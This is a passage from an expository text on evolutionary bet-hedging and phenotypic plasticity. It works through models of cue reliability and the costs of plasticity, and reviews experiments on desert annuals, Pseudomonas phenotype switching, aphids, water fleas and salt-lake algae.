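Most phenotypes can survive in more than one kind of year, so they are already partly generalists. For example, the 34-day tadpoles described earlier do fairly well in both dry and wet years. The ages between day 34 and day 48 lie in the dent of the fitness set, so whenever the best single age falls in that range, some mixture of 34-day and 48-day tadpoles does better than any age between.

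Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues find the right proportions by extending the line through the two phenotypes until it meets the axes. At one end is the 48-day tadpole, a complete wet-year specialist. At the other is an imaginary tadpole with a fitness of 2.94 in dry years and zero in wet years. No real tadpole is like this, because any tadpole that survives a dry year would also survive a wet one. The 34-day tadpole has the same fitness in each kind of year as a mixture of 38 per cent imaginary dry-year specialists and 62 per cent 48-day tadpoles, so it counts as 38 per cent specialised in dry years.

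Under Kelly's rule, the genotype as a whole should be 20 per cent specialised in dry years if they make up 20 per cent of all years. Each 34-day tadpole is 38 per cent specialised, so about 52 per cent of the offspring should be 34-day tadpoles (0.20 / 0.38). This mixture has a fitness of 0.59 in dry years and 1.94 in wet years, with a geometric mean of about 1.53. The best single age, about day 36, has a geometric mean of about 1.45, so hedging gives an advantage of roughly 5 per cent a generation.

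Because the real tadpoles are only partly specialised, the best mix of phenotypes changes faster than the frequency of dry years. As dry years increase from 0 to 38 per cent, the best share of 34-day tadpoles rises from none to all. Above 38 per cent, even 34-day tadpoles are not specialised enough for dry years, and the best genotype produces a single phenotype that metamorphoses a little earlier. A population of such frogs would show no variation in age at metamorphosis, despite living in a very uncertain climate.

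The range narrows further if the ability to produce two phenotypes itself lowers fitness. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues report that if it lowers fitness by 5 per cent, hedging is best only when fewer than 25 per cent of years are dry, although their formulas put the limit nearer 20 per cent. So hedging is best only when the environment is uncertain, the trade-off is strong, the frequency of dry years falls in the right range, and the ability to produce both phenotypes lowers fitness only slightly.

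### Two ways of reducing variance

A fixed generalist and a diversified hedger both reduce the variation in a genotype's fitness from year to year, but they do it differently. Starrfelt and Kokko separate the two by writing the variance of a genotype's fitness as ρσ², where σ² is the variance in the success of a single individual and ρ is the correlation in success between two individuals of that genotype in the same year. The earlier approximation for geometric mean fitness then becomes

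G ≈ μ − ρσ²/2μ

where μ is the arithmetic mean. A genotype can make up for a lower average by reducing σ², by reducing ρ or by reducing both.

The annual plants in the table of wet and dry years show the difference.

| Genotype | Individual variance (σ²) | Correlation (ρ) | Genotype's variance (ρσ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 0.044 | 1 | 0.044 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.040 | 1 | 0.040 |
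| Fixed generalist | 0 | – | 0 |
| Diversified hedger | 0.042 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

Each plant of the generalist genotype has the same success every year. A single plant of the hedging genotype faces about as much risk as a specialist, but its siblings face different risks, so the genotype is nearly as steady as the generalist. Biologists call the generalist's strategy conservative bet-hedging and the hedging genotype's strategy diversified bet-hedging. Starrfelt and Kokko argue that these are the two ends of a continuum. Compared with the dry-year specialist, for example, the hedger has a slightly lower individual variance and a far lower correlation between siblings, both of which make the genotype's success steadier.

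Haaland and colleagues object that Starrfelt and Kokko did not explain how a strategy could deliberately combine conservative and diversified bet-hedging. In their own model it can, for a trait whose fitness falls more steeply on one side of the optimum than on the other. A bird that breeds too early may miss the peak in its food supply and lose the whole brood, while one that breeds too late may only raise weaker chicks. If timing is uncertain, birds do best on average by aiming a little late. Haaland and colleagues call this shift insurance rather than bet-hedging, because it raises arithmetic mean fitness. When the optimum also moves between generations, an even later date maximizes the geometric mean, and this additional shift is conservative bet-hedging. The more a genotype varies its offspring, the smaller the additional shift becomes. So one genotype can combine both forms, and each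 partly replaces the other.

The correlation term also explains why spreading risk is not always useful. Starrfelt and Kokko describe a mother who lays two eggs, either in one nest or in separate nests, each with an even chance of flooding. Either way she has one surviving offspring on average, but with separate nests she is less likely to lose both. If nests flood independently and thousands of mothers share her genotype, using separate nests makes almost no difference to the genotype, because failures and successes cancel out across the mothers. Even a small disadvantage from building a second nest would then outweigh the benefit. If one storm floods every nest, a second nest nearby gives no protection. Starrfelt and Kokko raise the same doubt about the idea that females mate with several males to hedge against a poor one, since each female draws her mates more or less independently of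 the others.

Most environments fall between these extremes. When Starrfelt and Kokko let a quarter of the patches be dry in some years and three-quarters in others, the correlation among specialists drops from 1 to 0.25. The best hedger then produces 30 per cent dry-year plants instead of 44 per cent, which brings it closer to the wet-year specialist, whose arithmetic mean is higher. Dispersal can have this effect too, because seeds that travel further encounter more varied conditions. Dispersal is therefore also a way of hedging, and it reduces the need for dormancy.

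*Bet-hedging as a complex interaction* gives variation among places a larger role. In its simulations, variation in space and variation in time selected for similar amounts of random variation among offspring, and the two together selected for much more than either alone. Starrfelt and Kokko's argument assumes that individuals from all patches compete in one large population, and they acknowledge that competition within patches would change the calculation.

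### What counts as bet-hedging?

The usual definition of bet-hedging requires a loss of average fitness. A strategy that raises the average and lowers the variance is better on both counts, so hedging is not needed to explain it. Starrfelt and Kokko give the example of frogs that spread their eggs over several nests and have more surviving offspring on average than frogs that do not.

Yasui (2022) argues in *Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered* that this definition is too strict for field and laboratory work, and complains that reviewers reject studies in which the supposed hedger does not show a lower arithmetic mean. In Yasui's example, genotype A has fitnesses of 10, 15 and 1 in three generations, and genotype B has 9, 9 and 7. B qualifies as a hedger because it has a lower arithmetic mean (8.3 against 8.7) and a higher geometric mean (8.3 against 5.3). If B's last score were 9 instead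 of 7, its arithmetic mean would be 9 and it would no longer qualify, even though its way of life might be the same. Yasui adds that a real reduction in mean fitness can go unnoticed if the hedgers in a study are in better condition than the animals they are compared with. In an experiment on field crickets, females that mated with several males had a higher arithmetic mean in some generations than females that mated with one.

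Yasui therefore proposes to count as bet-hedging any strategy that raises geometric mean fitness and so protects a genotype from extinction in an unpredictable environment. Under this definition, he writes, "bet-hedging will be a universal law of biology". That breadth is also a weakness, because the definition gives no clear way to exclude a mutation that raises fitness equally in wet and dry years, which raises the geometric mean too. *The foundations of bet hedging* (2024), a reply in *Biology and Philosophy*, finds problems with both the orthodox definition and Yasui's, and proposes a richer classification of the ways organisms evolve in response to unpredictable variation.

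Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a strategy to have a lower expected fitness. Yasui is right that three generations of data cannot show whether it does, because the average depends heavily on which years occurred. But that is a reason to collect more data or to estimate the reduction another way. The reduction distinguishes hedging from ordinary improvement, and without it a biologist could not tell whether a trait evolved because it reduces risk or because it produces more offspring.

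### Grading the evidence

*Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* lists six categories of evidence for bet-hedging, from weakest to strongest, that Andrew Simons set out in 2011. The first is a description of a trait that might be a hedge. The second is a measurement of how unpredictable the relevant conditions are. The third is evidence that genotypes differ in how variable they are, or that some genetic mechanism produces the variation. The fourth is evidence that the different phenotypes have different fitnesses, and the fifth is experimental evidence that the strategy has a higher geometric mean fitness in a fluctuating environment. The sixth is evidence that the amount of hedging matches what theory predicts for the observed fluctuations.

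Simons applied this scale to 103 studies and, according to Yasui, found strong evidence in only 12. Yasui argues that the strict definition makes hedging look rarer than it is. However, the fifth category requires a higher geometric mean fitness, as does Yasui's own definition, so no longer requiring a lower arithmetic mean would not supply the missing measurements of the geometric mean.

Such measurements are hard to make because the value of a hedge depends on conditions over many generations. The years that matter most may be rare disasters. A study that misses them will find that the hedger does worse, while one that happens to include two droughts in five years will overestimate the benefit of hedging. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that predictions of the best mixture can be very sensitive to such errors. If hedging is worthwhile only when dry years make up between 50 and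 52 per cent of the total, a small error in estimating their frequency completely changes the predicted mixture. Biologists can reduce the problem by checking whether populations or species that face greater risk hedge more.

Variation among siblings has possible explanations other than hedging. It may be a harmless by-product of imprecise development, or the offspring may be responding to cues that the researcher has not noticed. Variation may also raise average fitness directly. For example, seeds that germinate in different years avoid competing with their siblings, a benefit that doesn't depend on reducing risk.

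The evidence that fruit flies hedge is good but incomplete. Individual flies differ markedly in whether they prefer light or shade and warmth or cool. Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, combined these preferences with weather records in a model of survival and reproduction, and concluded that hedging may explain the differences between individuals. *Serotoninergic Modulation* later compared flies from Finland, where light and temperature fluctuate more, with flies from Kenya. The strains differed in how variable their light preferences were, and the differences persisted in the laboratory, which suggests a genetic basis. These studies provide evidence in Simons' first three categories, but no one has yet shown that a fly's preference for light affects how many offspring it leaves.

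Some comparisons find no evidence of hedging. Annual killifish live in temporary pools, and their eggs survive the dry season in the soil. If the embryos hedge, those from less predictable places might be expected to vary more in how fast they develop. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* found no such link. This removes one of the better kinds of evidence for hedging in killifish but does not rule it out, since variation helps only within a certain range of conditions and another trait may already spread the risk.

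### Thirty generations of desert seeds

The strongest evidence from nature comes from the winter annuals of the Sonoran Desert, the kind of plant Cohen had in mind. Researchers at Tumamoc Hill in Arizona have followed marked plots for decades, recording how many seeds of each species germinate, how many seedlings survive and how many seeds they produce. Rainfall in the growing season causes most of the variation in reproduction from year to year, but some species are much more sensitive to it than others.

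This allowed Venable (2007), in *Bet hedging in a guild of desert annuals*, to test the theory's prediction that species whose success varies more should keep more of their seeds dormant. According to the Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks*, 21 years of data confirmed this, with a smaller fraction of seeds germinating each year in the more variable species. The Desert Laboratory takes this as proof that delayed germination is a hedge. Hedging predicts this pattern, which would be a surprising coincidence if dormancy were only a by-product of seed development. Still, species that differ in their response to rain also differ in other ways, such as seed size and growth rate, and a correlation across species cannot rule out all of these as explanations.

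Gremer and Venable (2014), in *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants*, calculated how much each of 12 species should hedge. They used the long-term records to build population models and find the germination fraction for each species that no alternative could displace. Delayed germination met the criteria for bet-hedging in all 12 because it lowered arithmetic mean fitness and raised geometric mean fitness. The predicted fractions matched the observed ones well, but only in models where crowding reduced a plant's success.

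This comes close to Simons' sixth category. It also shows that Cohen's simple rule is not enough for a real plant community. His model fixes a plant's yield in a good year, but in a crowded desert that yield depends on how many other seeds have germinated. A seed that waits can escape competition as well as drought. The models count both benefits, which makes it harder to say how much of the dormancy is due to risk alone. The fitness of alternative germination fractions also comes from a model, not from an experiment in which plants with different fractions compete for decades.

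In *Within-and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (2016), Gremer, Kimball and Venable studied which year seeds of 12 species germinate in, and when in the season. They found that the plants combine hedging with responses to cues about the coming conditions. Because those cues are imperfect, the plants still benefit from holding some seeds back.

### Bacteria that evolved to switch at random

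Some bacteria hedge against changes in their environment. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, about one in a million cells in a fast-growing population of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a persister, a cell that has stopped growing. Persisters do not add to the population while conditions are good, but they can survive an antibiotic that kills growing cells and then start a new population. The state is not inherited, since a persister's descendants include the same small proportion of persisters as any other population, as one would expect if all the cells follow the same random rule.

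In 2009 Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues published an experiment in which bacteria evolved random switching between visible forms. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes the design. The researchers started 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which does not normally switch this way, and moved each line back and forth between still and shaken tubes of broth. After three days in a tube, they spread the bacteria on a plate and looked at the shapes of the colonies. They discarded every colony of the type that had started the round, picked one colony at random from the most common new type, and used it to start the next round.

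Under this regime, a line had to produce a new colony type every three days. An ordinary genotype needed a new mutation each time, but one that switched at random between two forms would always have the other form present in large numbers. In two of the 12 lines, a genotype that switched this way appeared in the ninth round. Its colonies were opaque or translucent, depending on whether most of the cells had a thick capsule, and colonies of either kind gave rise to both.

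In one of these lines the team found nine mutations, one for each change of form. The last changed a single letter among the 6.7 million in the bacterium's DNA, according to Leiden University's *Bacteria evolve gambling behaviour* (2009), and was enough to cause the switching. It is in *carB*, a gene whose product helps make some of the building blocks of DNA and proteins. Later work, including *Bistability in a Metabolic Network Underpins the De Novo Evolution*, traced the switching to the cell's metabolism. The mutation slows one chemical pathway, and small random differences in the levels of the pathway's products then tip each cell into one of two stable states.

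When the researchers put the *carB* mutation into the original ancestor, it caused switching too. But they found that its spread depended on the earlier mutations, which had made the line less fit than the ancestor. So one mutation was enough to produce switching from the start, but it took eight rounds for the conditions that made switching an advantage to develop.

The experiment shows that a random switch can evolve quickly and displace genotypes that lack it, but it is less clear how much this reveals about hedging against droughts or cold winters. Rainey and colleagues attribute the result to two features of the design. The exclusion rule gave the common type a fitness of zero, and the bottleneck started each round from a single colony, which removed the usual disadvantage of producing badly suited offspring. They describe this explanation as suggestive but "not proven". Alternating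 between two environments may not be enough for such a switch to evolve. In another group's *Salmonella* experiment, seven rounds of alternating selection favored stretches of DNA that already made gene activity noisy, but no new switching genotype evolved.

The rule was meant to imitate an immune system, which learns to recognise the most common form of a microbe and then destroys it. In simulations of this rule, Eric Libby and Rainey found that switchers could invade when rare under a wide range of switching rates and bottleneck sizes, even when switching slowed their growth. The alternative forms did not need to be well suited to the environment, as long as they differed from the form under attack. A microbe evading an immune system can therefore gain from novelty alone, unlike Cohen's seeds, which give up some reproduction in good years for a strategy that suits the bad ones.

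*Decoding the spatiotemporal heterogeneity of bacterial virulence gene expression using single-cell approaches*, a 2026 review, presents *Yersinia pseudotuberculosis*, which infects the gut, as an example of hedging. Some of its cells produce RovA, a protein that helps them invade the gut lining, and others don't. The review interprets this mixture as preparation for different stages of an infection. But RovA is active at 25 °C and mostly shuts down at 37 °C, so some of the variation is a response to temperature rather than chance. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare how many descendants mixed and uniform populations leave over repeated infections.

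## When does a flexible response pay?

A hedger produces offspring suited to several kinds of year because it has no cue to which kind is coming. Wherever conditions vary, a plastic genotype with a perfect cue and no fitness penalty for plasticity would do better than hedgers, specialists and fixed generalists. Yet most species contain individuals with a range of fixed phenotypes, which *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* (Scheiner and Holt, 2012) describes as an apparent paradox. Many biologists tried to explain it by looking for a fitness penalty for plasticity, but most searches have found a small penalty or none, and unreliable cues may matter more.

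### Reaction norms

A reaction norm is the set of phenotypes that one genotype produces across a range of environments. On a graph of phenotype against environment, a fixed genotype has a flat reaction norm and a plastic genotype has a sloping or stepped one. For example, some water fleas (*Daphnia*) grow a short defensive spine on the head in clean water and a long one when they detect chemicals from predators.

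In summer, aphids reproduce without mating, which lets their numbers grow very quickly, but frost kills the offspring produced this way. As the nights lengthen, aphids switch to producing sexual offspring, whose eggs survive the winter. The share of sexual offspring rises from none to all along an S-shaped curve, which is the aphids' reaction norm to night length.

Plasticity can raise fitness only if an organism has a cue that predicts the conditions its phenotype will face, enough time to produce the phenotype before those conditions pass, and the machinery to detect the cue and build more than one phenotype. A sloping reaction norm may not be useful, since hunger or heat can change a body without benefiting it.

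### How reliable must the cue be?

In the earlier two-environment example with d = 2, a specialist has a fitness of 1 in its own environment and almost 0 in the other. The fixed generalist has a fitness of 0.135, and the half-and-half mix of specialists has 0.50. A plastic genotype instead develops whichever specialist phenotype its cue indicates, and the cue is right with probability a.

If individuals err independently, as when each seed responds to its own patch of soil, a fraction a of every generation suits the conditions and the rest leave almost no offspring, so the genotype's fitness is about a each generation. If plasticity lowers fitness by a proportion c, this becomes a(1 − c), and the plastic genotype does better than the half-and-half mix when a(1 − c) exceeds 0.5. With a cue that is right 75 per cent of the time, it does better as long as plasticity lowers its fitness by less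 than a third. With a cue that is right half the time, the plastic genotype produces the same half-and-half mix, because its offspring respond to meaningless differences in their surroundings. Some biologists have proposed that diversified hedging can arise this way.

The result changes if a whole generation receives the same cue and errs together. A wrong cue then multiplies the genotype's numbers by exp(−8), or about 0.0003, and the geometric mean fitness is

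exp(−8(1 − a))

For this to exceed 0.5, the cue's accuracy, a, must be above about 0.91, even if plasticity does not itself reduce fitness. A flexible response beats the fixed generalist only if the cue is right more than 75 per cent of the time, whatever the distance between the optima.

A genotype can also hedge against errors in the cue by producing the indicated phenotype in most of its offspring and the other phenotype in the rest. Kelly's rule for gamblers applies again, so the best share of offspring to match to the cue is about a.

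| Chance that the cue is right (a) | Individuals err independently | All err together, all offspring follow the cue | All err together, a share a of offspring follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The figures are long-run growth factors and assume that plasticity itself carries no fitness penalty. When all offspring share the same cue errors, a genotype that always follows a cue with 75 per cent reliability does far worse than one that ignores the cue and hedges. But a genotype that follows the cue with three-quarters of its offspring does better than the one that ignores it. A weak cue is therefore still useful if only some of the offspring follow it.

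Joschinski and Bonte, in *Transgenerational plasticity and bet-hedging*, use the aphids to show how this shapes a whole reaction norm. In their model, a summer-type offspring has a fitness of 4 if conditions stay mild and 0.1 if winter arrives, while an overwintering one has a fitness of 1 either way. If winter arrives with probability w, the share of overwintering offspring that gives the fastest long-run growth works out as

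(3.9w − 0.3) / 2.7

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. When winter is as likely as not, the best share is 61 per cent.

The mother uses night length as her cue to w. Suppose winter begins, on average, when nights reach 14 hours. If the standard deviation between years is 1 hour, a mother that experiences a 13-hour night faces a 16 per cent chance of winter, and 12 per cent of her offspring should be the overwintering kind. At 15 hours the chance is 84 per cent, and all her offspring should be overwintering. If the standard deviation is 4 hours, the best shares at 13 and 15 hours are 47 and 75 per cent. (These figures follow Joschinski and Bonte's formulas; their text swaps the 12 and 47 per cent.) With the reliable cue, the best reaction norm rises from no overwintering offspring to all of them between nights of about 12.6 and 14.7 hours. With the unreliable cue, it rises between about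 8 and 17 hours, and mothers produce a mixture throughout that range.

Joschinski and Bonte place plasticity and diversified hedging at opposite ends of one scale. A plastic genotype's offspring differ between environments, while a hedger's offspring differ within each environment. As the environmental cue becomes less reliable, the best genotype produces less variation between environments and more within each one.

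### Time to respond

A cue that matches present conditions perfectly may still predict later ones poorly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that conditions switch before the phenotype is ready. The cue then predicts the conditions the phenotype will face only 90 per cent of the time, and when it is wrong, the whole generation has the wrong phenotype. A genotype that always follows the cue has a long-run growth factor of 0.45, which is less than a hedger achieves with no cue.

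The risk depends on how long the response takes. A plant can start producing chemical defences while insects are feeding on it. A water flea's spine has to grow, so the cue for it must come earlier. Crowded aphids respond a generation ahead by producing winged offspring that can leave the colony. *Compensatory Development and Costs of Plasticity* points out that changes in body form usually take longer than changes in behaviour and so need earlier warning. Waiting for better information can help, but it leaves less time for development.

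### Costs and limits

A 1998 paper by Thomas DeWitt, Andrew Sih and David Sloan Wilson lists the constraints on plasticity that most later work uses, and separates costs from limits. As *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes the distinction, plasticity has a cost if a plastic individual has lower fitness than a fixed one with the same phenotype, and a limit if plastic development cannot reach the same range of phenotypes as fixed development.

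Plasticity can reduce an organism's fitness in five ways. The organism may have to maintain its machinery for sensing and responding even when it isn't using it. Producing a phenotype plastically may take more energy than producing the same phenotype through fixed development. Gathering information may take time or expose the organism to danger. Plastic development may be less precise than fixed development. The genes that make an organism plastic may also have harmful effects on other traits, or sit close to harmful genes on the chromosome.

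Unreliable cues and slow responses are two of the four limits on plasticity. Third, plastic genotypes may be unable to produce phenotypes as extreme as specialists can. *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity* notes some support for this, since the plastic range within a species is often narrower than the differences between species. Fourth, a structure added late in development may work less well than one built from the start.

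In 2010 Josh Auld, Anurag Agrawal and Rick Relyea argued that many of these constraints are the same thing under different names. They saw most of them as either a mismatch between phenotype and environment or a reduction in fitness caused by the ability to respond itself.

Freshwater snails can develop defences that don't match the threat they face. In *Plasticity constrained*, Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) raised *Physella virgata* snails with different kinds of sunfish, only some of which eat snails. The snails developed the same defences against all of them, although against a harmless fish the defences have drawbacks and no benefit. The snails detect sunfish, but their survival depends on whether the sunfish eats snails, so the cue's reliability depends on which species live in the pond. A response that raises fitness in a pond full of snail-eaters can lower it in a pond of harmless fish,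 where every snail develops defences it doesn't need.

### The cost of a spine and the cost of being able to grow one

A snail that always grew the same defences would also bear their cost, so that cost comes from the defences rather than from plasticity. Murren, Auld and colleagues (2015), in *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity*, argue that biologists often confuse the cost of a trait with the cost of plasticity. They explain the difference with three imaginary genotypes of water flea. One always grows a spine of 200 micrometres, one always grows a spine of 800, and a plastic one grows the long spine only when it detects predators.

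Suppose a flea with the right spine for its water has a fitness of 1, a flea with the wrong one has 0.6, and the plastic flea has 0.95 in both kinds of water. The 0.4 that the long-spined flea loses in safe water is a cost of the phenotype. It loses nothing in dangerous water, where the short-spined flea loses 0.4 instead. The 0.05 that the plastic flea loses is a cost of plasticity, and to measure it a biologist has to compare the plastic flea with a fixed flea that has the same spine in the same water. Murren and colleagues add that a true cost of plasticity should appear in every environment, including those where the plastic flea never grows its long spine.

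Even if plasticity reduces fitness only slightly, that reduction can determine which genotype does better when one environment is rare. With these numbers, and with fleas of the same generation meeting different conditions, the plastic genotype has a lower average fitness than the short-spined one if fewer than one flea in eight meets a predator. Above that frequency, the plastic genotype's advantage grows quickly.

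The kind of cost also matters. Ernande and Dieckmann (2004), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity in Spatially Structured Environments*, modelled reaction norms under two of the costs on DeWitt's list. They found that maintenance costs, unlike production costs, make organisms better adapted to common environments than to rare ones. Suppose an environment occurs with frequency f, and matching it better brings a benefit b each time it occurs. An organism incurs a production cost k only when it makes the phenotype, so it gains if fb exceeds fk, and f cancels out. It incurs a maintenance cost m all the time, so it gains only if fb exceeds m, which is harder when f is small.

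### Searching for the cost

The usual test takes many genotypes or families, raises some members of each in two environments, and fits an equation such as

W = α + βz + γp

where W is a family's fitness in one of the environments, z is its phenotype there, and p is its plasticity, measured as the difference between its phenotypes in the two environments. The term βz accounts for the cost or benefit of the phenotype itself. If γ is negative, families that are more plastic have lower fitness than others with the same phenotype, which suggests a cost of plasticity.

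DeWitt ran an early test of this kind with 29 families of a freshwater snail that develops differently near predators. He looked for three constraints: lower growth or fecundity, less precise development, and a narrower range of phenotypes. He found evidence only for the first, as families with more plastic shells grew more slowly. But he attributed the slow growth to a defensive behaviour that keeps snails from feeding and that tended to occur in the same families. This behaviour may protect snails from predators, a benefit he did not measure, so the slow growth is not clearly a cost of plasticity.

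The main summary of such work, *The fitness costs of developmental canalization and plasticity* (Van Buskirk and Steiner, 2009), combined 27 studies of 16 plant and 7 animal species. Fitness costs of plasticity were no more common than those of staying the same in all environments, and both were usually mild. Large costs appeared only in studies with small samples. Of the other factors examined, only environmental stress was related to the cost, and that relationship was marginal.

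Of the 536 estimates that Murren and colleagues report, 262 were positive, 262 were negative and 12 were zero, as one would expect if plasticity had no consistent effect on fitness. However, about 20 per cent of the estimates were statistically significant in each direction, when chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent. This could be because plasticity lowers fitness in some species and raises it in others, but Murren and colleagues suggest more mundane reasons: researchers may leave out non-significant results, small samples give more false positives, and researchers who run several tests on genetically linked traits can count one effect many times.

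Studies still disagree about whether plasticity has a cost. *Field-based insights to the evolution of specialization* compares two related plants and reports no significant cost of plasticity in the specialist, *Polygonum hydropiper*. In the generalist, *P. persicaria*, it reports a significant cost of plasticity in the share of resources that goes into reproduction, but only in crowded shade. *Life-history trait plasticity and its relationships with plant adaptation and insect fitness* reports that every significant correlation between plasticity and fitness in the grain aphid was negative, whereas an earlier study of the cabbage aphid found no significant correlations. The grain aphid result may be a cost of plasticity, but a simple correlation can't separate that from the cost of the phenotypes themselves. *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity alter the cost of plasticity in Pristionchus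 pacificus* cites a study that found the cost of the water flea's spine to be negligible, although the spine is the textbook example of a cost.

### Why is the cost so hard to find?

The simplest explanation is that being flexible barely reduces fitness. Murren and colleagues expect this for most organisms, because carrying a few extra genes that are usually switched off takes little energy. They cite a comparison of more than 900 genes between *Daphnia* that tolerate a wide range of salinity and *Daphnia* that tolerate a narrow one. The two groups did not differ in how much they transcribed these genes, in the length of the proteins or in the energy needed to make them.

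Selection may also have hidden the disadvantages of plasticity, since genotypes whose plasticity greatly reduces their fitness should disappear from natural populations before biologists can study them. Maherali, Caruso and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive Value and Costs of Physiological Plasticity to Soil Moisture Limitation*, therefore used lines of wild oat bred from crosses between natural populations, because crossing can recreate those genotypes. A response can also become less wasteful as it evolves. The ancestor of baker's yeast had one gene whose protein both detected the sugar galactose and helped digest it, so the yeast had to keep making some of the protein even when galactose was absent. The gene later duplicated, and one copy now encodes a detector that the cell makes in small amounts, while the other encodes an enzyme that it makes in large amounts only when galactose is present.

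The test may also miss a cost that exists. Families with the longest spines near predators are often those whose spines lengthen most, so z and p rise together and the regression cannot reliably separate their effects. In simulations, Auld and colleagues found that this can bias the result. Differences in condition can also hide a cost. A well-fed animal may be both more plastic and more fertile than a starved one, even though resources used for plasticity are not available for reproduction. If so, costs should be clearer under stress, which fits the weak relationship that Van Buskirk and Steiner found.

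About half of the traits in a synthesis of plant transplant experiments showed no significant plasticity. *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* argues from this that costs or limits must often constrain plasticity. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a trait may stay the same when the same value is best at every site, or a small response may have escaped detection.

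Murren and colleagues prefer an explanation that holds even if having a flexible response does not itself reduce fitness. Selection maintains a response only when organisms use it. Suppose a mutation spoils a drought response and lowers fitness by 10 per cent in a drought, but only one generation in twenty experiences drought. The average disadvantage is about half a per cent a generation, so such mutations persist for longer than they would in a species that always lives in drought. If they arise faster than selection removes them, the response decays.

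Heather Maughan and colleagues tested this with the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which forms tough spores when food runs out. They grew five populations for 6,000 generations in conditions that did not select for making spores, and all five lost the ability. They then measured how often mutations destroy the ability and calculated how quickly it should disappear through mutation alone. If being able to make spores reduced fitness, selection would have removed the ability sooner. They found no sign of this in four populations. The fifth lost the ability faster, but the damaging mutation may have spread because it happened to occur in a cell with a beneficial one. In *Escherichia coli*, the loss of the ability to use various foods also closely followed the mutation rate.

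The evidence is mixed. Yeast in a constant environment gained fitness from many mutations that disabled its nutrient-sensing systems. This would be expected if sensing had a cost, but the benefit may have come from the change in growth instead. Murren and colleagues also concede that few studies directly test whether unused responses decay, and that the argument depends on organisms using different genes in different environments, which may be rare.

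They make an exception for learning. An animal that learns has to try out many behaviours that fail, and it performs worse than a specialist until it finds a good one. It may also need a larger brain, which uses energy that could have gone into reproduction. The immune system searches in a similar way when it produces new antibodies. In these cases the organism becomes plastic by trying out many possibilities, so the fitness lost to producing the phenotypes is hard to separate, even in principle, from the fitness lost to being plastic. The comparison also depends on when a biologist measures performance, since a young learner may do worse than a fixed generalist and an experienced one may do better.

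### Does plasticity evolve to match predictability?

If unreliable cues are the main obstacle, organisms should evolve weaker responses where conditions are harder to predict. The strength of the best response follows from a simple model. Suppose the best phenotype varies between generations around an average of 0 with variance σ², and a cue with the same average and variance has a correlation of ρ with it. A genotype develops a phenotype equal to b times the cue. With the bell-shaped fitness curve of width 1 used earlier, its average log fitness is

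−σ²(1 − 2bρ + b²)/2

which is highest at b = ρ. A genotype should therefore respond fully to a perfect cue, half as strongly to a cue with a correlation of 0.5, and not at all to an unrelated one. A full response (b = 1) beats no response (b = 0) only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. In the example with two environments, a cue that is right 75 per cent of the time has a correlation of exactly 0.5, which is why that was the threshold for beating the fixed generalist.

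Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, tested the prediction with *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga that lives in salt lakes. They kept 32 lines for about 500 generations in water whose salinity changed at random twice a week. All lines had the same long-run average and variance of salinity, but the correlation between one salinity and the next differed, with target values of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.9. They measured predictability as ρ², the share of the variation in salinity that the previous salinity explains, so −0.5 and 0.5 count as equally predictable even though salinity makes larger jumps when the correlation is negative.

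The researchers then kept all the lines at a medium salinity for ten days, moved samples into weak or strong brine, and tracked the cells' size, internal complexity and chlorophyll for another ten days. They counted a line as more plastic if its samples in weak and strong brine differed more. At the end, lines from less predictable environments were less plastic, and predictability explained 62 per cent of the differences between lines. Lines with correlations of −0.5 and 0.5 were about equally plastic, so the size of the jumps did not seem to matter. Populations that each descended from a single cell gave similar results, so the brines had not merely selected different genotypes during the test.

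Leung and colleagues also kept four lines at constant salinity. If maintaining plasticity substantially reduced fitness, these lines should have lost some of it, because they never needed it. They remained about as plastic as lines from highly predictable environments. Leung and colleagues infer that unpredictable change selected against plasticity more strongly than any loss of fitness from maintaining it did. Four lines are too few to exclude a small loss of fitness, and 500 generations may be too short for an unused response to decay through mutation. Researchers followed such decay in *Bacillus* for 6,000 generations.

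The effect on individual cells was modest. Across the whole test, the salinity of the brine explained about 20 per cent of the variation between cells, and the interaction between salinity and past predictability explained 1.5 per cent. Plasticity was unrelated to past predictability in the first hours, when cells swell or shrink passively, and during the days of fastest growth. Biologists usually measure microbes in that fast phase, so they would have missed the result. The experiment did not compete more plastic lines against less plastic ones, so it shows that plasticity evolved in the predicted direction but not how much the change improved fitness. *Phenotypic plasticity evolves at multiple biological levels in response to environmental predictability* (Leung, Grulois and colleagues, 2023) later extended the work to the alga's molecular responses, which had also become less plastic under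 unpredictable conditions.

An experiment with fruit flies at the University of Oxford had a different outcome. Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, kept nine populations for 11 generations, three in each of three temperature regimes. One regime was a constant 27 °C. Another rose and fell between 21 and 33 °C in the same eight steps every day. The third used the same eight steps in an order that the researchers reshuffled every week. One of their hypotheses was that random variation would favour more flexibility, the opposite of the prediction that the algae experiment supported.

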